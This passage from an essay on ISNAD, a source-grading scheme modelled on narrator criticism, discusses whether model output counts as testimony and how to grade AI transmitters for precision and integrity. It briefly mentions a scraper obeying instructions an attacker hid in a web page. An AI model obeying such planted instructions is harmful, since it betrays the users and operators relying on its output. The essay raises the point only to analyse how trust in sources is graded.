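ISNAD partly allows for this by grading the source as the first transmitter. Its documentation warns that if an operator marks a fake publisher as reliable, accurate software can still produce a high chain grade. The separate critic is meant to catch such cases, but it can only compare a claim with what the knowledge base already contains, so a new false claim from a trusted source would probably get through. The premise therefore holds only when other evidence shows that the origin was in a position to know, which the oral historian's questions to the bridge keeper were meant to establish.

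#### Is a model's output testimony?

Some philosophers would reject the comparison with narrators. Richard Moran argues that a person who tells you something offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. A model can't be held to a promise or lose its reputation as a person can, so on this view its output is closer to a thermometer reading. In 2020, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed a middle category, "quasi-testimony", for machine output that resembles human testimony and has to meet similar standards.

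Raja replies that the comparison concerns function and that models are not moral agents. This argument is convincing for precision, because an error rate means the same thing for a witness, a thermometer and a model. Lackey's example of the creationist teacher also suggests that listeners can learn from accurate statements whatever the speaker believes.

Integrity applies less well to AI systems. Raja redefines it as resistance to manipulation, such as whether a scraper blocks instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. This is worth grading, but it differs from honesty. Critics rejected everything from a known liar because lying revealed something about the person's character. A scraper that obeyed one hidden instruction may still be accurate on every page without one, and its developer can fix the weakness quickly.

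ISNAD 3.2 makes marks against integrity permanent but lets a transmitter rejected for inaccuracy recover. Permanent marks make sense for a publisher who invents stories, but for software they would be fair only if they applied to the faulty version. The people who chose to deploy that version would need their own record. Raja recognises that grading people raises questions of fairness and power at work, and leaves them open.
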